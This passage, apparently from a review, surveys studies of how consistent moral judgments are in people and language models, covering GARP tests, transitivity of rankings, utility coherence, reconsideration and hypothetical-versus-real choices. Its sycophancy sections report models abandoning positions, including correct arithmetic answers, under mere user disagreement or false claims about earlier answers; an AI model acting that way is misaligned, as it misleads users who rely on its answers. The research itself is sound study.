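The first choice implies that (1, 3) is at least as good as (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6). The second implies that (0, 6) is at least as good as (1, 4), which is better than (1, 3). So no ranking that counts more survivors as better can fit both choices.

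The 1,745 participants were American adults recruited online in 2016. Everyone answered all 21 menus twice. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. These results are for the baseline, where a person could commit up to 152 violations of GARP.

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
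|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who chose any compromise | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated random choices | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated choices that follow the group's average response to each menu | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated consistent choosers who slip once | 39% | 76% | 1 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants had no violations. The overall pass rates slightly overstate people's consistency, because about 31% of participants gave the same extreme answer to every baseline menu, which cannot violate GARP. Those who compromised provide a better test, and they still outperformed simulated choosers that followed a perfect ranking except for one random mistake.

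Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a "rightness function" to the group's average answers:

$$v(c,s) = \alpha^{1/\sigma} c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians, and $\sigma$, which was close to 2 in every version, measures how strongly choices respond to the price. Maximising this function on a menu gives the share of soldiers saved:

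$$\frac{s}{S} = \frac{1-\alpha}{(1-\alpha) + \alpha\, r^{\,1-\sigma}}.$$

| Version | Weight on civilians | Soldiers saved when $r$ = 1.17 | Soldiers saved when $r$ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 55% | 88% |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 43% | 81% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 22% | 58% |

The weights moved in the direction expected if consent matters. Individuals mostly moved that way too, and 69% of participants never sacrificed more of a group because it was unwilling, compared with under 1% of simulated choosers who followed the participants' average responses. Someone can therefore give different answers in the two versions and still follow one ranking within each.

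### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues presented these results as evidence against psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* calls perhaps the most influential theory from research on sacrificial dilemmas. On this theory, a fast emotional process makes people object to harming the one, and a slower reasoning process leads them to add up the lives. Fiery Cushman and Greene had suggested that the emotional objection might be non-negotiable, so that nothing could be weighed against it. If so, people should never want a compromise, because every compromise kills some civilians. But 71% of participants chose at least one, and those who compromised in a given version did so on about nine of the 15 menus that allowed it, which is too many to be explained by stray clicks.

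Greene answered in a 2023 letter to the same journal that his theory leaves room for compromises. He also argued that it allows people to respond to incentives, and he cited earlier work in which emotional and utilitarian assessments are combined, according to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023). Cosmides and colleagues replied that this misses their main finding, that the compromises were consistent with one another. Simulated choosers who respond to incentives still commit dozens of violations of consistency. The work Greene cited also has no step that picks the best available option, so they concluded that no version of his theory could explain the results.

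The reply is convincing against a theory with an absolute prohibition, but it goes too far in ruling out every version of the theory. If each of two processes contributed a graded score, and people chose the option with the best total, that total could be a rightness function and their choices would satisfy GARP.

GARP also cannot show how someone made their choices, because a simple rule can pass it just as careful weighing can. For example, someone could always aim to spare half the civilians and save half the soldiers. Apart from rounding, this rule picks the option with the largest product $c \times s$ on every menu, so it passes GARP. A person can follow it without remembering any earlier comparisons, although Guzmán and colleagues argue that conscious reasoning could not produce consistent compromises because it would require remembering up to 435 comparisons between options. Participants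 as a group did not follow this rule, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

### People ranking kinds of wrong

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) tested transitivity using comparisons that involved no quantities to trade off. The 28 participants judged which of two moral violations was worse, and the researchers compared each person's choices with three models. Everyone's choices were consistent with a single ranking that most of their answers followed, and also with a mixture of rankings. A single-ranking model that allowed only a little error fit poorly. A statistical comparison favoured the mixture, which suggests that people are uncertain how to rank wrongs but are transitive at any given moment.

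When each person gives a limited number of answers, the test has to allow for chance, so choices judged "consistent with" transitivity could still depart from it slightly. Researchers later used the same moral violations and the same three models to test language models. They could read the probabilities directly, so they did not need to allow for chance.

### Nine models out of 39

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied GARP to 39 models using a five-question survey. The questions covered withholding the truth to spare someone's feelings, letting machines make morally significant decisions, using personal data without consent, risking harm to a few to save many, and restricting individual autonomy for the common good. Models answered on a scale from 0 to 5.

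Answering a survey once creates no trade-offs, so Seror limited the combinations of answers a respondent could give. In a simplified version with two questions, one round might allow only answers that add up to seven. A respondent whose true answers are 4 and 2 then has to decide which one to raise. Each model went through 161 rounds with different limits, choosing each time from 100 randomly drawn combinations.

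Even a consistent model could violate GARP, because the 100 combinations might leave out its favourite. Seror therefore compared each model's consistency score with the scores of simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. A model passes at the 5% level if its score is higher than 95% of theirs. Some models would pass by luck, and the table shows how many. Its last column assumes that all 39 models chose at random and independently.

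| Level | Models that passed | Passes expected from luck | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.4 | 6% |
| 5% | 7 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | 1% |

The totals are unlikely to be due to luck alone, so some of the models probably had fairly stable preferences. But one or two of the seven that passed at the 5% level may have passed by luck, and the results don't show which. Seror points out that every developer had at least one model among the seven. Thirty models, more than three quarters of the sample, could not be distinguished from random choosers even at the 10% level.

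Model size doesn't explain which models passed either. The seven include both GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Some models may have failed because it is hard to compare 100 rows of five numbers. In easier tests with two goods and few budgets, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on Afriat's index, according to Andrews.

For the seven models that passed the test at the 5% level, the estimated ideal answers were close to neutral, between 2.2 and 3.06. Seror warns that these estimates assume a consistency that no model fully had.

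### Five models and seven wrongs

Wasson and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to the human study by Regenwetter and colleagues. In early 2026 they tested five language models on the same seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, and violations of liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each of the six blocks, which ran from severe to mild, had one example of each kind. In the most severe block, the physical harm is a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the disloyal act is an American ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

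Each block had 21 pairs, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. Each model therefore gave 12 sets of answers, one for each block and order, for a total of 60. The table shows how many sets fitted one ranking loosely (a majority on every pair) or strictly (at least 90% on every pair), and how many fitted a mixture of rankings. The last column counts the blocks in which both orders gave the same ranking or the same violations.

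| Model | Loose (of 12) | Strict (of 12) | Mixture of rankings (of 12) | Same in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models have only partial and unstable rankings. The results look better when compared with random guessing, which would meet the loose standard in about one of every 416 sets. Most of the 24 failures were also narrow. Seven options form 35 triples, and random answers would make about nine of them circular. In 15 of the 24 failed sets, only one triple was circular, so reversing a single answer out of 21 would have restored a perfect ranking.

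The mixture test is harsher than it looks because it makes no allowance for small deviations. Suppose a model judges x worse than y with probability 0.99, y worse than z with 0.99, and x worse than z with 0.95. The triangle sum is 1.03, just over the limit of 1, so the set fails, though few people would call these judgments incoherent. At least three of the eight sets that met the strict standard failed the mixture test.

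All 28 human participants fitted a mixture, but only 13 of the 60 model sets did. This comparison is also limited because the human test allowed for chance and the model test did not.

### When the order reverses the ranking

Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 blocks. In that figure, a swap of two neighbouring wrongs counts as much as a complete reordering. Wasson and colleagues published every ranking, so small changes can be separated from large ones. For the 14 blocks in which both orders met the loose standard, the table shows how many of the 21 pairs changed places.

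| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Pairs that changed places, by block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17, 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18, 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek kept nearly the same ranking. The other three models almost reversed theirs in these blocks, which means that for nearly every pair they favoured the same number, "1" or "2", regardless of which wrong it stood for.

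Yet all of these sets meet the loose standard. Position alone can produce a perfect ranking. If an experimenter always lists seven wrongs in the same order, a chooser who always picks the first of each pair will rank them in that order, and will produce the opposite ranking when the order is reversed. Transitive answers collected in only one order are therefore weak evidence that a model is ranking wrongs at all.

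Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, but human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts in every block, and five of the six physical harms involved animals. A model that ranks physical harm first may therefore be responding to severity, or to cruelty to animals, rather than to physical harm as a principle.

All of these results come from first-token probabilities, without reasoning. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the rankings more orderly. Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens came much closer to satisfying the axioms of rational choice.

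### What averaging adds

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and ran the tests again. Four of the five models now met the loose standard and fitted a mixture of rankings. All four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, and ranked the other principles in much the same order. Gemini had failed the mixture test in all 12 sets but passed it when its probabilities were averaged.

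The averaged rankings for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok match no individual set, but GPT-5.2's is identical to the ranking it gave in the fourth block, in both orders. The abstract's description of these averaged rankings as matching no individual set is therefore wrong for GPT-5.2.

A small example shows how two failures can average to a pass.

| | x worse than y | y worse than z | x worse than z | Fits a mixture? |
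|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | No |
| Reversed order | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 | No |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 | Yes |

The original order fails because 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.60 is 1.25. The reversed order fails in the opposite direction, since 0.85 + 0.90 − 0.55 is 1.20. Combining the two orders cancels the opposite answers and leaves choices close to indifference, which easily satisfy the test.

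Averaging doesn't always tidy things up. Llama 4 had at most five circular triples in any single set, but 11 in its average.

Wasson and colleagues call the tidy averages an artefact. That seems right for averaging across blocks, because killing stray cats and hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler are different acts. Averaging over the two orders is easier to defend, because it cancels a pull towards one position, as Huang's method does. The published averages combine both steps, so we can't tell from them how much each step contributes to the tidiness. Averaging only the two orders within each block would separate the two effects.

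The human results may also have benefited from pooling answers, since Wasson and colleagues cite the study by Regenwetter and colleagues as an example of research that does this. If so, it is fairer to compare those 28 people with the models' averages, where four of five pass, than with the 60 separate sets.

### Why another study found coherent preferences

The best-known claim that models do have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave models many choices between two outcomes and fitted a Thurstonian model, which assigns each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and some random variation $\sigma$:

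$$P(x,y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. They found a high degree of coherence, and more of it in larger models.

The basic result also holds in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fit. The figure for Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, was 93.6%, so these results give little sign that larger models' choices fit a ranking better.

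Part of the disagreement with Wasson and colleagues comes only from different standards. A utility that predicts 94.4% of choices still gets about one in 18 wrong. If those errors fell at random, about 70% of seven-option sets would have at least one answer that contradicts the ranking. Some of those sets would contain a cycle and fail a test that allows none. DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both studies, and its two results are compatible because a ranking can predict nearly all of the model's choices even if the model fails three sets of 12.

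Consistency also depends on the options, because outcomes that differ greatly are easy to rank. When one patient is better off on every count, for example, almost everyone gives that patient the kidney. Wasson and colleagues chose wrongs of roughly similar severity, which are harder to rank. The research group MINT took 100 of the options used by Mazeika and colleagues and made each one slightly better or worse in steps. A coherent model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. MINT found that models sometimes failed this test and have "some way to go" to be fully coherent. Since MINT started from the same options, the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found seems partly due to how far apart their options were.

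*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' position bias was concentrated where the two options had similar utility. Any method that gives each option a single score has to combine the answers from both orders, so a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent instead of inconsistent. A decline in position bias could also explain some of the improvement with model size, because a model that loses this bias will seem to gain coherent preferences even if its views are no more settled than before. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B was less biased, and GPT-4o showed little or no bias.

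However, order and wording do not explain every cycle. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models to choose whom a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Across models, violations remained when the researchers held the prompt and the order fixed.

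Their formal test makes a strict demand: if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Choices based on a single ranking can fail this test if some options are judged more erratically than others, so a failure does not rule out every Thurstonian model. A cycle like the athlete's is harder to reconcile with a single ranking, because no set of average utilities can produce one.

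Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several rankings. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human data. In simulations, the method was reliable only up to four rankings. They interpret the multiple rankings as a sign that models hold plural values. But it also took 4.9 rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has more people, a question with one correct answer. Multiple rankings may therefore reflect patchy knowledge or inconsistent guessing as easily as competing values.

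The mixture idea also seems to conflict with Wasson and colleagues' finding that no mixture fitted 47 of the sets. But the two studies again used different standards. Chawla and colleagues showed that several rankings often predict choices better than one, which can be true even if no mixture fits exactly. They also pooled answers across prompts and orders when estimating the rankings.

Of the three explanations, averaging has the most direct support, because Wasson and colleagues changed only the averaging and mixed results became tidy. The evidence for the other two, the options and the handling of order, is less direct. Researchers could settle the question by running the options from *Utility Engineering* through the transitivity tests one order at a time, then pooling the orders and counting how many more sets pass.

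## Giving people and models a chance to reconsider

Most researchers stop once they find two answers that conflict, but some present the cases again, which helps to show why the answers differed. A person or model that has a view but applied it carelessly should produce fewer conflicts the second time and stand by the new answers later, whereas one that was wavering at random should produce about as many conflicts, but in different pairs.

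Measuring whether reconsideration helps requires counting the conflicts that appear as well as those that disappear. Suppose a volunteer rates many pairs of equivalent cases by tossing a coin to give each case a 3 or a 4. The ratings will differ in about half the pairs. If the volunteer rates them all again the same way, about half of the pairs that differed will now match, which looks like careful revision, but about half of the pairs that matched will now differ, so the volunteer is no more consistent than before.

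Time alone doesn't seem to produce much lasting revision, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's third round suggested.

### Second thoughts about equivalent cases

Veronika Luptakova, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi gave people an explicit chance to reconsider in *Fallible but improvable*, which they presented at ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology. In their main study, 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the cases in each pair morally equivalent, so they counted any difference between the two ratings as inconsistent.

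Everyone then rated the cases again in one of three ways. One group saw the cases on separate screens, and another saw both cases of a pair on the same screen. The third group also saw them together, but first looked at their earlier answers and said whether those were consistent. The inconsistency score in the table is the gap between a person's ratings of the two cases in a pair, added up over all five pairs, so it runs from 0 to 25.

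| | Separate screens | Same screen | Same screen, after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differed at first | 61% | 60% | 63% |
| Of those, pairs that then matched | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Of those, pairs that stayed the same | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Of those, pairs that moved further apart | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Average inconsistency score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average inconsistency score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
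| Average of each person's reduction | 23% | 38% | 48% |

Overall, 62% of the pairs differed at first. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because even a 5 and a 6 counted as inconsistent, and the average gap in the pairs that differed was about 1.7 points. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found that people change about half of their ratings within a week even when the case stays the same.

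The share of conflicts that people resolved is weak evidence of revision, since a volunteer who answered by tossing a coin would resolve half of them. The inconsistency score is better evidence because it covers all five pairs, including any whose answers matched at first but later conflicted. Random changes in answers would have left the average score unchanged, but it fell in every group.

It fell further when people saw the cases together, by a small but statistically reliable margin. Landy and colleagues found that judging cases side by side can reverse moral judgments, so a new rating does not always correct a mistake. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted matching answers, and it is easy to give two cases the same number when they are on one screen. Asking people to rate the cases separately a week later would show whether the new ratings lasted.

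The further gain from the prompt, from 38% to 48%, was not statistically significant and may be smaller than it looks. People resolved almost the same share of conflicts with and without it, and the group averages imply reductions of 46% and 42%. The published percentages differ because they average each person's own reduction, so someone whose score rose by only two points, from 1 to 3, counts as a 200% increase.

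People who openly recognised an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it. But some recognised an inconsistency and left it alone, while others resolved one without acknowledging it.

Two ratings can match and both be wrong. Suppose both cases deserve a 2, and a participant rates them 2 and 5. Changing either rating to match the other lowers the inconsistency score by three points, but both ratings are correct only if the participant changes the 5 to a 2. If the participant changes the 2 to a 5, both are wrong.

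### Noticing other people's inconsistencies

The prompt may have added little because people often miss their own inconsistencies. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments with UK-representative samples of 814 and 1,623 people. In both, people were more likely to recognise inconsistency in someone else's judgments than in their own.

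The larger experiment tested three explanations for the gap. The first was that people overlook conflicts they would rather not find. Having to account for one's judgments is supposed to weaken that tendency, but varying how accountable participants were made no difference. The second was that people put more effort into reviewing other people's answers than their own. They did spend longer on other people's answers, but the extra time explained only a fraction of the gap. The third was that people have too little insight into how others reason. The researchers used low confidence as a sign of limited insight and found no support for this explanation.

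Confidence is an imperfect sign of accuracy, though. A volunteer who rates two cases differently may have noticed a distinction that the ratings don't reveal, and someone who doesn't realize this will not feel unsure about calling the volunteer inconsistent. People who find more inconsistencies in others are therefore not necessarily judging them more accurately.

According to the London School of Economics announcement *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers suggest that people ask others to scrutinise their moral views. This could help even if outsiders sometimes see a problem where there is none, since the person can reply with the reason they overlooked.

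### Giving up a principle

People can also resolve a conflict by revising a principle instead of a verdict. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, used the Transplant dilemma, in which killing one person for their organs would save five dying patients. Most people reject the killing, yet most also agree that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives".

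In the first experiment, people judged six short stories in the morning and then rated their agreement with that principle on a slider. The last story was Transplant for one group and had nothing to do with morality for the other. Of the 195 participants, 67 returned about six hours later and rated the principle again. Among those who returned, the Transplant group agreed with the principle less than the other group did, by 0.79 standard deviations in the morning and 0.59 in the evening. The slider had no numbers, which made it hard to remember and repeat the morning's rating.

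In a second experiment, which 117 people completed, some participants rated the principle only in the evening. Among them, someone who had read Transplant still had a 67% chance of agreeing with the principle less than someone who had not, where 50% would mean no effect. They had not rated the principle straight after judging Transplant, so a wish to look consistent with an answer they had just given is unlikely to explain the difference.

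About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not come back, although their morning ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did. Six hours is also a short time over which to test whether a moral belief lasts. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have read the principle in a weaker sense, without taking "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person. Transplant may have clarified the sentence for them without changing a belief.

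A convinced utilitarian would say that people should have kept the principle and changed their verdict on Transplant. The experiments can't settle that disagreement, because changing either the principle or the verdict restores consistency.

Public bodies face a similar choice when people's verdicts conflict with official principles. Luptakova's thesis *Inconsistency in moral judgements* (2025) reports how 389 people, a representative UK sample, would ration healthcare. Standard principles require helping the group with the more severe condition when two groups of patients are equally large, but 44% of respondents did not always do so. Most of the others rejected a different standard principle, that enough very minor burdens can outweigh a very large one. The thesis suggests that limits on adding up small burdens might be more popular, though this would not settle whether they are right.

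### Models with and without written reasoning

Thinking about reasons can also change people's verdicts. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral norms than people who relied on intuition. In the third experiment, people who thought about their intuitions showed no such change, so extra thought alone was not enough. The results show which way answers moved, but not whether they became more consistent.

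For a language model, the closest equivalent is to turn on its written reasoning. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) had five models judge 100 scenarios in a thinking mode and in an instant mode, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Each model answered three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The scenarios included ten pairs that differed only in wording and ten sets of three that differed only in a detail such as someone's age, race or occupation. The last two columns show how many of the ten pairs and ten sets received matching verdicts.

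| Model | Verdicts that changed with thinking | Average reasoning tokens | Reworded pairs: instant, thinking | Demographic sets: instant, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 | 10, 9 | 9, 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 | 9, 9 | 8, 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 | 10, 9 | 7, 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 | 10, 10 | 8, 9 |

Reasoning changed few verdicts, and chance explains some of the changes. When a model answered each of the 100 scenarios three times in the same mode, its answers disagreed on up to 7 of them. Variation of that size would flip fewer than 5% of majority verdicts, so reasoning probably changed some verdicts for DeepSeek and Qwen. Claude's steadiness is less informative because its reasoning was only 33 tokens long, or about two dozen words.

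The models did not clearly become more consistent. Across all five, matching verdicts fell from 48 of 50 to 46 on the reworded pairs and rose from 41 of 50 to 45 on the demographic sets. The rise amounts to one or two sets in each of three models, though Madur calls it substantial and recommends reasoning as a sensible default where fairness matters.

Madur also found that reasoning brought the models closer to one another on the 21 scenarios that had divided them in instant mode. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, the average number that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Some of this rise is due to chance, because some disagreements will vanish by chance in any set of scenarios chosen for disagreement. All five models had agreed on the other 79 scenarios, but after reasoning, one model disagreed with the rest in four of them. Over the full 100, agreement between pairs of models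 rose by only about one percentage point.

None of the scenarios has an official right answer, so a changed verdict could be an improvement or a mistake. Agreement between models doesn't help us tell which, since they may all have learned the usual answers to famous dilemmas from their training text.

### Pressure with and without reasons

Another way to make a model reconsider is to disagree with it. Changing its answer just because someone disagrees is sycophancy, unlike changing it in response to a good argument. To tell these apart, researchers can vary either the social pressure or the reasons given, while keeping the other the same.

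In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch gave eight models 78 dilemmas and measured how their preferences changed on a seven-point scale. In one experiment, the researchers applied pressure without giving an argument. They named a position that the model had not favoured and said who had supposedly chosen it before. GPT-4o switched to that position 91% of the time when told it was its own previous answer, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. The facts of the dilemma stayed the same, so new moral reasons cannot explain the difference. The five newer models switched far less often, between 12% and 42% of the time, even when told the position was their own.

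In the cases where a model had switched, Wang and Koch then repeated the false claim and added an argument for the model's original view. Seven of the eight models dropped the planted position in 53% to 74% of these cases. The models seem to have been responding to the argument, but it also named their original view, which may have had an effect of its own. A message of the same length that named the view without defending it would show how much the reasons contributed.

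In another experiment, every opposing position came with a persuasive argument. The models moved 30% to 50% of the way to positions up to two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way to positions at least four points away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the arguments without knowing how far each position was from the model's own. Most of the effect remained when the researchers took these ratings into account, so weaker arguments for the distant positions do not explain most of it. Wang and Koch point out that a distant view may be correct, so a model that resists it may be rejecting a correction.

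They also put seven of the models into discussions with three copies of themselves, which argued for assigned positions. The five more capable models became more confident of their first view even when two copies opposed it and one supported it. Three of the five lost confidence when all three copies opposed it. Wang and Koch interpret this as a response to the number of opponents, which is not evidence. But each copy also gave an argument, so a model facing unanimous opposition read three arguments against its view and none for it. A model that weighed only the arguments could have reacted the same way.

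### What a flip rate hides

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separates the effect of pressure from ordinary variation. Huang and Zhang showed a model a question, an answer it had already given and one line from a user, then asked it to answer again. In the control version, they deleted only the user's line. They measured the line's effect in percentage points by taking the flip rate, or how often the model changed its answer, and subtracting the control's flip rate, which is the noise floor.

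The user either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the answer without offering a different one, and gave no argument in either case. The table shows the effects of a mildly worded line of each kind on four models that judged 240 short moral stories.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38 points | 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 points | 4 points |
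| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 points | 15 points |

The ten models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. A test that used only one kind could therefore make GPT-5 mini look very sycophantic or hardly sycophantic, depending on which kind it used.

Huang and Zhang also tested GPT-6 Astra, but they left it out of these statistics because they added it after finalizing their main tests. Its reasoning cannot be turned off, so they had to attach an encrypted record of its earlier reasoning each time they asked again. Nine of the other ten models ran without visible reasoning, so a direct comparison is difficult.

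As with people choosing between kidney patients, models' answers shifted most in close cases. The effects of both lines were nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model's own answers were fairly evenly split than on stories where it always gave the same answer. When Huang and Zhang started from an answer that the model gave only occasionally, nine of the ten models tended to return to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user wrote. Measuring only how often answers changed would count these returns as deference to the user.

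The moral stories come with consensus labels, but Huang and Zhang did not treat those labels as the truth, so they repeated the test with arithmetic. A short program updates two counters for several rounds, and the model has to say whether one counter ends up above a threshold. These questions have correct answers, so each flip is either a correction or a mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models each answer 100 questions, get 50 right and change 30 answers when a user objects. If one model changes only wrong answers and the other changes only right ones, the first ends with 80 right and the second with 20.

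| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 28 | 2 | 76 |
| Model 2 | 8 | 22 | 36 |

Both have a flip rate of 30%, but one has improved and the other has got worse.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved like Model 1. The line in which the user stated the opposite opinion moved its wrong answers 51 points more than its right ones. The objection often prompted it to redo the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six civil lines, and 85% to 94% of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved more like Model 2. The same line moved its right answers about 17 points more than its wrong ones, and it switched sides in 98% of its replies without visible working.

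Only the arithmetic test, among the designs in this section, can show whether greater consistency also means greater correctness. It did not for Sonnet 4.6, which became more accurate by changing its first answers. Written working could also make the model more consistent in an error. Huang and Zhang replaced its earlier answer with either a derivation containing one deliberate mistake or just the resulting wrong value. When users questioned the answer, the model was more likely to keep it if it had seen the derivation. It still corrected the faulty derivation in 38% to 57% of its replies, depending on what the user said, and abandoned a correct derivation in only 4% to 6%.

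## From hypothetical choices to conduct

A volunteer who chooses patient A to receive a kidney all twenty times they answer a questionnaire has a stable answer, but a hospital would want to know whom the volunteer would choose if the kidney were real. The two choices can differ for three reasons.

- **Principle and case:** the volunteer says that years of life should decide, then picks A, who would gain fewer.
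- **Hypothetical and real:** the volunteer picks A on paper, but picks B when both patients are waiting down the corridor.
- **Recommendation and action:** the volunteer advises a surgeon to choose A, but signs the form for B when the decision is the volunteer's own.

### Five mice or one

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave students a trolley dilemma that seemed real. In the laboratory, an electroshock machine was wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

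In the laboratory, 84% of 192 students pressed the button. Of another 83 students who only read about the situation, 66% said they would press it.

Both groups had also rated ten ordinary trolley-style dilemmas. Among those who read about the mice, students who approved more of sacrificing one to save many were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no link). For the real decision in the laboratory, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Measures of psychopathy, empathy and enjoyment of hard thinking did not predict the real decision either. However, students who approved more of sacrifice pressed faster, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable.

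Some students may not have believed in the shocks. On average, students said they had been 55% sure that none would come. Hindsight may have raised that figure, because they answered during the debriefing that revealed the truth. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) suspect that the fame of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which also used fake shocks, made students wary. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) point out that leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results.

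### Did the ratings really fail to predict?

The researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior". Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the effects of hypothetical moral preferences on real-life and hypothetical behavior*, objected that a link that is significant in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant.

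Bostyn and Roets accept the point but say the study was too small for that test. They add that it had at least a 97% chance of detecting a real-life link as strong as the hypothetical one. The published results suggest the chance was lower, because they imply a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real-life odds ratio, which includes 2.14. The real-life group was larger, but this helped less than its size suggests because only about 31 of its members left the button alone, compared with about 28 in the hypothetical group.

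Bostyn and Roets also report two Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. One favours no difference between the groups by 3.47, and the other favours a stronger link in the hypothetical group by 5.11. Comparing the two, they conclude that a stronger hypothetical link is about 1.5 times more credible than no difference. But the factors appear to have different baselines. If the analysis started by treating a stronger and a weaker hypothetical link as equally likely, the data could at most double the probability of a stronger one, so 5.11 must compare a stronger link with a weaker one. On a common scale, the figures favour no difference over a stronger hypothetical link by about two to one, which is weak evidence.

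Timing is another problem. The hypothetical group read about the mice right after rating the ten dilemmas, whereas the laboratory group waited one to two weeks. People change many of their ratings within a week even when nothing is at stake, so the delay alone could have weakened the link.

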